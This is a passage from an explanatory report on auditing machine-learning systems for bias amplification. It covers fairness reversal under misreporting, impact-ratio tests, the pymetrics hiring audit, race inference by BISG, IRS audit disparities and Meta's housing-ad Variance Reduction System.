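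The same problem can affect language models. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports experiments in which models were repeatedly trained on synthetic text based on a set of biographies. Demographic disparities grew while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, improved. A developer monitoring only the usual quality measures would have missed the growing disparities.

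### When people adapt to the classifier

People may also change what they report to get a better decision. For example, an applicant for social services might understate their income. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) showed in *Unfairness Despite Awareness* that such misreporting can make a model with a fairness constraint less fair than the baseline model. They call this effect fairness reversal.

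In the invented example below, a programme accepts everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. At the baseline cut-off of 60, the gap between the groups is 20 percentage points. A fairness constraint raises the cut-off to 70, which halves the gap.

| Cut-off | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 60 | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| 50 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
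| 40 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

If everyone can add up to 20 points by misreporting, a cut-off of 60 accepts anyone whose true score is at least 40, and the gap is 10 points. A cut-off of 70 accepts anyone whose true score is at least 50, and the gap is 25 points. The constraint had worked by rejecting people with scores between 60 and 70, more of whom were in group A. Those people can easily get accepted again by misreporting, and so can many others from group A who score just below them.

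Estornell and colleagues proved that when decisions use a single score, such a reversal occurs for some range of manipulation if and only if the constrained cut-off is higher than the baseline one. The proof assumes that as the cut-off increases, the gap rises to a single peak and then falls, as it does in the table. The constraint is likely to raise the cut-off when the advantaged group is overrepresented just above the baseline cut-off. The amount of manipulation also matters. If people could add only 10 points, the constraint would still help, because the gap would be 20 points with the constraint and 25 with the baseline.

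The researchers then simulated manipulation on three real datasets, using models with several features. Reversals were common in data on law students and on crime in US communities, but infrequent in the COMPAS data. The community records describe places, not applicants who could misreport anything, so they are a better test of the mathematics than of human behaviour. The stricter model could also become more accurate than the baseline, because fewer unqualified people got past it.

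*Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) argues that keeping the constraint secret, which might seem to prevent this, leads to the rejection of qualified people. A developer who can close the gap by lowering the cut-off avoids the condition for reversal, at least when there is a single score.

Retraining on data from people who have adapted can also create a lasting disparity, even if developers enforce fairness each time they retrain, according to research that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reviews. The effect may differ when people respond by acquiring real skills instead of misreporting. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), an overview of this research, concludes that fairness constraints can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve its qualifications under some conditions and raise long-run welfare under others.

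## Measuring whether a system in use has amplified bias

With access to a system's decisions, an auditor can measure disparities among real people instead of simulated ones. The audit has five steps:

1. Define the decision, the groups and the harm.
2. Choose what to compare the system with, such as a baseline model or the earlier decision process.
3. Calculate the gap in each, with a margin of error.
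4. Break the results down by site, role and combinations of protected attributes.
5. Repeat the measurements as new decisions come in.

It is best to settle the first two steps before seeing any results. An auditor or developer who tries ten measures on ten groups will probably find some results that make the system look bad and others that make it look good.

Even defining the decision can be difficult. A hiring system may produce a score, then a recommendation based on a cut-off, and a manager who has seen both may then make an offer. The gap can differ at each stage, and it also depends on who counts as a candidate. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe software that searches a platform's profiles and suggests ten people to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the selection rates depend on whether the auditor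 counts everyone on the platform or only people with suitable qualifications.

A measured change in bias needs its own margin of error. Suppose loan officers approved men at a rate 10 percentage points higher than women, and the model that replaced them has a gap of 15 points. Each gap has a margin of error of 4 points. The gap grew by 5 points, but the margin of error for that change is √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points, so the model may not have amplified the disparity.

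### Testing an impact ratio

Suppose hiring software recommends 360 of 600 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, and the impact ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which is below the warning level of 0.8. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor calculates

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together, here 57.9%. The result is 0.15/0.053 = 2.8. If the software were equally likely to recommend people from either group, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 120 white and 20 Black applicants and the same selection rates, z would be only 1.3, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

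The test checks whether the gap differs from zero, not whether the impact ratio is below 0.8. In the larger example, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.60 to 0.94, so the auditor can be fairly sure that the software recommends white applicants more often, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The selective employer's ratio is 0.75, which fails the 0.8 test, although its hiring rates differ by only half a percentage point. The other employer passes with 0.81, even though it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white ones. The 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb for enforcement, not a legal definition of discrimination, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*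 reports that the responsible US agency is close to withdrawing the guidelines that contain it.

### Disparities in pymetrics' hiring models

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to real decisions. The data came from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's employees from other players, then used it to recommend applicants who played like those employees. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

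The company aimed to debias every model before using it. Its data scientists searched for the combination of game features that predicted best with the least bias, then tested the model on a reference group of past players. This group usually had more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each protected group. If the impact ratio was below 0.8, they retrained the model or abandoned it.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Every other racial group also passed the 0.8 test. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

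| Applicants | Recommended, all positions | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 8.5% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 9.7% | 35.4% |

Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.62%) had adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications. If these models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants would have gone forward.

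Combining positions can hide a disparity in one of them if the others have none. Suppose an employer recommends 60% of 1,000 Black applicants and 60% of 1,000 white applicants for warehouse jobs. For analyst jobs, it recommends 40% of 250 Black applicants and 60% of 1,000 white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.67 for analyst jobs but 0.93 for both jobs together. Combining positions can also produce a gap that exists in none of them, if one group applies more often for jobs with low selection rates.

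The figures for Black women and Black men are not directly comparable with those for Black applicants as a whole. Black women and Black men are each compared with the combination of race and sex that has the highest selection rate, which tends to be higher than the highest rate for any race as a whole. Even so, the table shows why an auditor should count the people affected as well as the positions. Only 8.5% of positions had adverse impact against Black women, but those positions received nearly 44% of Black women's applications.

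### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Testing many positions produces false alarms. If all 772 models recommended Black and white applicants at equal underlying rates, about 39 would still have a statistically significant gap by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%.

The auditor first calculates a p-value for each position, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if only chance were at work. The auditor then sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with 0.05 × k/m. The largest p-value at or below its limit counts as significant, as do all smaller ones. With five positions, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.2, the first three are significant. Without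 the correction, the fourth would be as well.

In the pymetrics data, the correction cut the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. The correction matters most for estimating how common adverse impact is. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate.

### What the pymetrics data leave open

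About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and more than half of the positions had too little data for the test on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect their results to understate the total adverse impact. The results probably do undercount the positions and people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't. The data also don't show who would have done well in the job or whom the employers hired.

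The study had no baseline models either. It shows that disparities persisted in models from a company that tried to remove them, but not whether the debiasing narrowed or widened them.

An earlier audit reached a more favourable conclusion. In 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined pymetrics' source code, the records of seven completed models and the full data for one of them (*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, 2021). They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model through the process by manipulating the data on a client's employees, but the fairness tests caught every attempt. pymetrics passed the audit, which it had paid for through a grant to the auditors' university.

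The two findings are compatible. Wilson and colleagues checked whether models passed the 0.8 test on the reference group before deployment. By agreement with pymetrics, they did not examine combined groups or the company's checks on models already in use. They noted that the reference group might not represent applicants for a particular job.

Raghavan and Kim explain that including equal numbers from each racial group in the test data doesn't solve this problem, because the members of a group may still differ from the real applicants in education or work experience. A developer can make a model look fairer by adding well-qualified members of a disadvantaged group to the test data, without changing anything for the people who apply. The mismatch between test data and applicants could explain the disparities in the pymetrics data, but some clients also had customised models or tests, so it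 may not be the only cause.

### Running the baseline model silently

To isolate an intervention's effect, a developer can run the baseline model alongside the live one. Only the live model's decisions take effect, and staff don't see the baseline model's output. Because both models receive the same cases, differences in who applied cannot explain why one has a larger gap. In the example below, each group has 1,000 applicants.

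| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 460 | 350 |
| Only the live model approves | 40 | 30 |
| Only the baseline model approves | 60 | 80 |
| Neither approves | 440 | 540 |

The live model approves 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a gap of 12 points. The baseline model approves 52% and 43%, a gap of 9 points. The intervention appears to have widened the gap by 3 points. The margin of error for this change is

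1.96 × √[(d_A − m_A²)/n_A + (d_B − m_B²)/n_B]

where d is the share of a group on which the models disagree, m is the live model's approval rate minus the baseline model's, and n is the size of the group. Here d is 0.10 for group A and 0.11 for group B, m is −0.02 and −0.05, and the margin is 2.8 points. If each model had judged a separate set of 2,000 people, the margin would have been 6.1 points, too wide to detect the change.

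The live model also approves 70 fewer people in total, and a stricter cut-off can change the gap by itself. The auditor should therefore raise the baseline model's cut-off until both models approve the same number of people, then repeat the comparison. If the gaps then match, the gap widened because the live model approves fewer people, not because it ranks them differently.

pymetrics could probably have run such a comparison on its past applicants. At the researchers' request, it scored 939 of them with 495 of its models, most of which were for jobs they had never applied for. If the company had kept a baseline model for each position, it could have scored the applicants with that too. The researchers had sampled 1,000 people, but the company had changed its infrastructure over the years and results for the other 61 were unavailable. A developer should therefore save the software that prepares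 the inputs along with the baseline model.

A silent run cannot show what happens after a decision. Staff might override one model more often than the other, and applicants might adapt to the live model. It also cannot show whether the 80 people in group B whom only the baseline model approved would have repaid a loan.

Measuring such effects requires both models to make real decisions. An organisation can randomly assign each case to one of them and compare the results. If one model would influence the other's results through staff or later training data, randomising whole offices is safer, although ten offices provide far less information than thousands of separate cases.

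In a staged rollout, offices switch to the new model in random order. Each month, the auditor compares the offices that have switched with those that have not, so a recession or a seasonal change is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the model. The comparison ends once every office has switched. Both designs expose some people to whichever model turns out to be worse, so it makes sense to do the silent run first.

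### One training run is weak evidence

Comparing one live model with one baseline model can still mislead, because training is partly random. For example, the random seed (the number that starts a computer's random number generator) affects the order of the training examples. Two models trained in the same way with different seeds can have different gaps, and an auditor might wrongly attribute that difference to the intervention.

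In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) measured this variation in speech recognition. They adapted the same model six times on 460 hours of recordings, changing only the random seed. The model performed worst for Black speakers, and its word error rate for them varied by 4.68 percentage points between runs. The usual 95% error bar was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for randomness in training.

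Ordinary testing would have missed this. The six models' overall error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on new recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a more varied collection.

The researchers also varied how much the model compressed the audio. In nine runs that combined three seeds with three levels of compression, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. But compression explained about 90% of the variation in the gaps by age and sex. With 960 hours of more varied training data, the seed mattered less than compression on most measures.

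This study tested compression, not a fairness intervention, and used only one family of models. An auditor can apply the same calculation elsewhere, but has to measure the variation between seeds for each kind of system. Ginjala and colleagues divided the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates by the overall error rate. The standard deviation of this measure across seeds was 0.108. If an auditor trains n models of each kind, the difference between their average gaps has to exceed

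1.96 × 0.108 × √(2/n)

before chance in training becomes an unlikely explanation. The threshold is 0.30 with one model of each kind and 0.13 with five. Both figures are rough, because six runs give only an approximate standard deviation.

A disparity in the deployed model affects people whether the fairness intervention or the random seed caused it. An auditor needs several training runs to tell which did. A developer can run several baseline models on the same cases without using their outputs in decisions, which is much easier than deploying each one.

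### Checking the system repeatedly

Auditors who monitor a live system face the multiple-testing problem again. If they test a fair system every month at the 5% level, on that month's data alone, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Retesting all the accumulated data each month also produces too many false alarms, especially if the auditors stop as soon as a result is significant.

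Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a method that allows an auditor to look at the data at any time. It works like a series of bets that the system is unfair. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and observes one decision from each group at a time. After each pair,

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(a − b)]

where a is 1 if the person from group A got the favourable decision and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for group B. The stake λ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and an algorithm sets it using only earlier results.

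If both groups have the same selection rate, the auditor's gains and losses cancel out on average, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the auditor checks. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm therefore raises the alarm when the wealth reaches $20.

Suppose the system approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and λ stays at 0.25. In 36% of pairs, the system approves only the person from group A and the wealth grows by a quarter, while in 16% it approves only the person from group B and the wealth shrinks by a quarter. In the remaining pairs, the wealth does not change. At the resulting average growth rate, the wealth reaches $20 after about 87 pairs. Halving the gap between the groups' approval rates roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it.

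Few systems have exactly equal rates, so an auditor may want to ignore gaps below some tolerance ε. Chugg and colleagues do this by splitting the starting money between two bets, one for each direction of the gap. One bet uses a − b − ε in place of a − b, and the other uses b − a − ε. The alarm sounds when either bet has multiplied its stake by 2/α, which is 40 times for a 5% risk of a false alarm.

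The researchers compared the betting method with repeated standard tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction for repetition, the standard tests raised far more false alarms than intended. Halving the significance level at each new test mostly prevented this but made the tests slower to detect real unfairness. The betting method kept false alarms within the intended limit and almost always detected unfairness fastest at a given rate of false alarms. It also remained valid when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through. However, it may miss a brief disparity.

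Chugg and colleagues' version detects a gap but not whether it has been amplified. To test for amplification, an auditor with a silent baseline model could bet on the difference between the two models. For each person, the auditor would subtract the baseline model's decision from the live model's, counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0, and use the results as a and b. The wealth would then tend to grow only if the live model's gap differed from the baseline's. The same limits on λ keep the wealth from becoming negative, so the guarantee on false alarms still holds, although Chugg and colleagues did not test this variant.

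## Estimating disparities when group or outcome is unknown

To make these calculations, an auditor must know each person's group and, for error rates, what the right decision would have been. Often one or both are unknown. US lenders are generally not allowed to ask applicants about race except for mortgages, and lenders don't learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid.

### Inferring race from a name and address

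The usual substitute for missing race data is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the racial make-up of everyone with a given surname in the US census, then adjusts for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / sum of these products for all races

Here P(area | race) is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator that has used the method to look for discrimination in lending, gives the example of a person called Smith who lives in California. According to the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), 22.22% of Smiths are Black and 6.03% of Black adults live in California, so the product is 0.0134. The products for all six racial and ethnic groups add up to 0.0806, so the probability that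 this person is Black is 0.0134/0.0806 = 16.6%. In practice the area is much smaller than a state, usually a few blocks.

The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications that included the applicant's race. In 95% of random pairs of a Black and a non-Black applicant, the method gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black. The equivalent figure for American Indian and multiracial applicants was only 68%.

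BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Relatives who live near each other violate this assumption, and marriage can too. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out that a surname a woman takes from her husband reflects his race, not necessarily hers. The resulting bias is the product of three quantities: how common such surnames are, how much they lower the probability assigned to the woman's own race, and how much these women's outcomes differ from those of other women of their race.

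Two recent methods address gaps in surname data. About 10% of people have surnames that are not on the census list, and the CFPB left them out. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) estimates the probability of each race for these people with a model trained on the listed names. *ℓBISG* (2026) doesn't need a table of surnames by race, which few places have.

### From probabilities to a gap

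Many auditors assign each person to their most likely group and then compare the groups. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) showed how this can go wrong. They imagined a richer neighbourhood with 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poorer one with those numbers reversed. An auditor who knows only addresses counts everyone in the richer neighbourhood as group A and everyone in the poorer one as group B.

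The first two lending policies in the table are theirs, and the third is an added example. Each gap is group A's approval rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

| Approvals depend on | Richer area (A, B) | Poorer area (A, B) | True gap | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Income, with a preference for group B | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
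| Group only | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 20 | 8 | 3 |

Under the first policy, the auditor counts 30 approved members of group B as group A, and 30 rejected members of group A as group B. Both errors widen the measured gap. Under the third policy, the errors mix people with high and low approval rates, which narrows the gap.

The last column uses an alternative that Chen and colleagues proposed. Each person in the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B, and the reverse in the poorer one. This method estimates the gap correctly if neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group. It understates the gap if members of group B are approved less often than their neighbours in group A, as under the third policy.

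Chen and colleagues inferred race from address alone in about 17 million mortgage applications that also recorded the applicant's race. Assigning each applicant to a single group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. The overstatement grew when they assigned only people with at least a 90% probability of belonging to one group, a rule that left 63% of applicants unclassified.

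Adding names does not remove the problem. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average monthly car insurance premiums for people of their age and sex in their postcode. Premiums were $2.66 higher for Black voters than for white voters when race was self-reported, and $3.42 higher when each voter was assigned their most likely race.

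About 22% of the people whom the method classified as Black were white, and this mixing alone would have reduced the estimated gap to $1.71. But the errors were also related to neighbourhood, and therefore to premiums, which pushed the estimate above the true gap. For Hispanic voters, the method slightly understated the gap, estimating $3.32 instead of $3.55.

### Bounds on the gap in US tax audits

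An auditor can look for two estimates that lie on either side of the true gap. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) did this for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so they inferred it from first names, surnames and addresses.

Their first estimate uses weights, as above. The second is the slope of a line showing how the audit rate rises with the probability of being Black. If Y is 1 for people who were audited, B is 1 for Black taxpayers, and b is the inferred probability of being Black, then

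weighted estimate = true gap − average covariance of Y and B among people with the same b / variance of B

slope = true gap + average covariance of Y and b among people of the same race / variance of b

A positive covariance means two quantities tend to rise together. If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. In the lending example where approval depends only on group, the richer neighbourhood is 70% group A and has an approval rate of 54%, while the poorer one is 30% group A and has a rate of 46%. The slope is 8/0.4 = 20 points, which is correct, while the weighted estimate is too low. With a preference for group B, the covariances have opposite signs, and the estimates are 18 and 115 points, both above the true gap of 10.

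Elzayn and colleagues applied the method to about 148 million tax returns for 2014. They estimated that the audit rate was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for others, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. To check the signs of the covariances, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that include race. Both covariances were positive overall, and matches in six other states gave similar results. They could not confirm that the second covariance was positive among taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

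The result depends on the check, because bounds that allow for every possibility consistent with the data were too wide to show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others.

BIRDiE, a method from *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), gives a single estimate by assuming instead that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other recorded characteristics. Married surnames can violate this assumption too. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers inferring race from surnames alone, so that the estimate no longer depends on how addresses relate to credit decisions. However, this makes the inferred probabilities less accurate. In the CFPB's test, the correlation between the inferred probability of being Black and reported race was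 0.70 with addresses and 0.40 without them.

### When rejected people have no outcome

Selective labels are outcomes that are recorded only for some decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden, such as whether an untested patient has a disease, from those that arise only after a favourable decision, such as whether an applicant repays a loan. Kallus and Zhou showed that training on such records can harm a group. Auditors also cannot calculate true positive rates from them.

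Suppose a model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay. If none of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, the model's true positive rate is 100%. If all 400 would have repaid, it is 540/940, or 57%. These bounds require no assumptions about the rejected applicants, but they are too wide to be very useful.

Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range of possible values for a model's true positive rate. Suppose a lenient loan officer handles another 1,000 applicants, approves 900, and 720 repay. If applicants are assigned to the officer at random, both sets should contain about the same number of people who would repay. That number is between 720 and 820, depending on how many of the 100 rejected applicants would have repaid, so the model's true positive rate is between 66% and 75%. This estimate fails if the officer receives easier cases or offers terms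 that make repayment easier.

The lender could also approve a random sample of the people the model rejects. If it approves 50 of the 400 and 25 repay, about 200 of the 400 would have repaid, and the true positive rate is 540/740 = 73%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 79%, and the lender has to make 25 bad loans to get this estimate.

The gap between two groups' rates is more uncertain than either rate. If the true positive rate is between 66% and 75% for group A and between 60% and 72% for group B, the gap could be anywhere from 15 points in group A's favour to 6 points in group B's. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what can be learned from such incomplete data about the best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy.

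Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of the random audits the IRS conducts for research to simulate other ways of choosing which Earned Income Tax Credit claimants to audit. Every rule in the table selects 1.45% of claimants, and the rates by race are weighted estimates.

| Basis for selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
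| Predicted overclaiming of tax credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Selecting audits by predicted overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the actual disparity, while selecting them by predicted total unpaid tax reversed it. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came mostly from undeclared business income, and the claimants with the most undeclared business income were disproportionately not Black. The simulation only approximates the IRS's selection model, which is confidential, but it is good evidence that the choice of target caused much of the gap. Without the random audits, nobody could have known how much unpaid tax the alternative rules would find.

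### Comparing success rates

Outcome tests compare success rates among the people a system selects, so they need no information about the people it rejects. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender may have held Black applicants to a higher standard. Similarly, if police find drugs or weapons less often when they search Black drivers than when they search white drivers, this suggests that they search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

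*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which this reasoning fails. Some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75% chance. For Black drivers, the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance, whatever their race. Searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, so the test indicates bias against Black drivers even though officers hold both groups to the same standard.

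The test can miss real bias for the same reason. If officers searched white drivers only above a 40% chance of success and Black drivers above 5%, they would search the same people, with the same success rates. A success rate is an average over everyone above the cut-off, so it also depends on how far above the cut-off they are. This problem is called infra-marginality. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of LinkedIn, explains that it also affects audits of hiring algorithms.

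Simoiu and colleagues developed a threshold test that jointly estimates each group's risk distribution and cut-off. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
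| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test suggests bias against Asian drivers, but the threshold test estimates similar cut-offs for Asian and white drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% versus 13%), so the outcome test would suggest bias against white drivers. But the threshold test estimated a lower cut-off for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%).

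These cut-offs depend on the model used to estimate them, because different cut-offs can produce the same search and success rates. Simoiu and colleagues assume that risk follows a particular family of curves and that differences between departments shift risk in the same way for every race. They also assume one cut-off per race in each department, although their main finding held in simulations where the cut-off varied between stops.

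Another test, by Anwar and Fang, compares officers of different races. If officers are unprejudiced, the rankings of drivers' racial groups by search rate and by search success rate should not depend on the officer's race. The test cannot detect a bias that all officers share.

Auditors usually have a model's scores and cut-off, so they can avoid much of the problem by comparing only people who scored just above the cut-off. If those from group B repay more often than those from group A, the score underrates group B near the cut-off. This comparison requires many cases near the cut-off.

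### Whether an intervention amplified the gap

An auditor can run a baseline model silently beside the live one and compare their disparities. Although both models score the same people, errors in inferred race don't cancel out in this comparison if the intervention changes how decisions relate to race among people with similar names and addresses. The table uses the two neighbourhoods again, with race inferred from address alone.

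| Model | Richer area (A, B) | Poorer area (A, B) | True gap | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75%, 75% | 25%, 25% | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| First intervention | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Second intervention | 78%, 68% | 32%, 22% | 28 | 50 | 20 |

The first intervention stops the model from using addresses, but the model then relies on other proxies, so the true gap stays the same. Both estimates still show a large improvement. The second intervention widens the true gap by 8 points, but neither estimate changes because each neighbourhood's total approval rate stays the same. If the model from the first intervention were the baseline and the original model were the live one, the audit would wrongly report amplification.

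Inferring race from all the model's inputs, not just names and addresses, can prevent this. Chen and colleagues showed that the weighted estimate is then correct, because people with the same inputs get the same decision. The inferred probabilities must be accurate for every combination of inputs, which in practice requires a sample of people who have reported their race.

Such a sample would also let an auditor bound the change in the gap. Elzayn and colleagues' two formulas still hold if Y is the live model's decision minus the baseline model's. The auditor would have to recheck the signs of the covariances for this difference, because signs that hold for each model separately may not hold for it.

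Missing outcomes make it harder for an auditor to tell whether an intervention has amplified gaps in error rates. An organisation can estimate the error rates of both models by approving a random sample of the people the live model rejects. Bounds alone will rarely show whether a gap has grown, since a range from −6 to 15 points is too wide to detect a change of 3. Outcome tests provide even weaker evidence, because an intervention that makes the cut-off stricter for everyone can change the groups' success rates by different amounts without treating either group less fairly.

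## Audits from outside and the laws that require them

Auditors without access to an operator's records can still send cases to a system and compare the results. In a paired test, they submit two cases that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and repeat this until chance is unlikely to explain any difference. Such tests can reveal a disparity, but they seldom show whether a fairness intervention caused it, because outsiders usually can't switch the intervention off. Meta's advertising platform is an exception, because advertisers can turn on a fairness intervention by changing how they label an ad.

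### The settlement over housing ads

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for discrimination in housing ads. The complaint alleged that the algorithms that choose who sees these ads relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. A court approved a settlement within a week. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). The two sides agreed on targets for the system in January 2023, and the Justice Department said court oversight would last until June 27, 2026.

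Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an ad, for example everyone in a certain city, and Meta's software picks which of those people see it. The settlement compares the two audiences. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for a single ad:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

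The delivered share is a group's share of the ad's impressions (the times it was shown to someone). If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would reduce it to zero. Variance therefore measures a kind of bias amplification relative to the eligible audience.

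A group's eligible share is its share of all the ads that the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days. If half of the audience are women but they saw 60% of those ads, women's eligible share is 60%. Meta infers each person's race from surname and address with BISG, using a probability cut-off of 50%, so errors in that method affect the variance by race.

Meta must keep the variance by gender below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and the variance by race below 10% for 81.0% of them.

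### How the system changes who sees an ad

VRS acts when Meta delivers an ad, through a component that Meta trained for this purpose. It does not retrain the models that predict which ads people will click on. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the design. Ads compete in an auction for each free space on a person's screen, and the highest total bid wins:

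total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality score

Suppose an ad has a bid of 1.00 and a quality score of 0.50, and its strongest rival has a total bid of 1.80. Without VRS, the multiplier is 1, so the ad's total bid is 1.50 and it loses. A multiplier of 1.4 raises the total to 1.90, and the ad wins.

Meta trained two neural networks, one for gender and one for race, and VRS raises a bid only if both outputs favor it. Training rewarded each network for every impression that went to an underserved group and penalized it for every impression that went to an overserved group. Each network receives a numerical summary of the person's activity and the direction of the ad's current variance, but not the person's gender or race, so it can work only if that activity acts as a proxy for the group.

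In a two-week test on Meta's platform, VRS reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for gender and 30% for race when it could only raise bids. When it could also lower them, the reductions were 76% and 54%. Lowering a bid takes an impression away from an overserved group, but if another advertiser wins the space, nobody in the underserved group gains.

### The same ad with and without the system

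Imana and colleagues tested VRS by buying ads as ordinary advertisers. They ran pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turns VRS on. Real housing ads must carry this label, so the unlabeled ad in each pair could not be for housing. They instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20.

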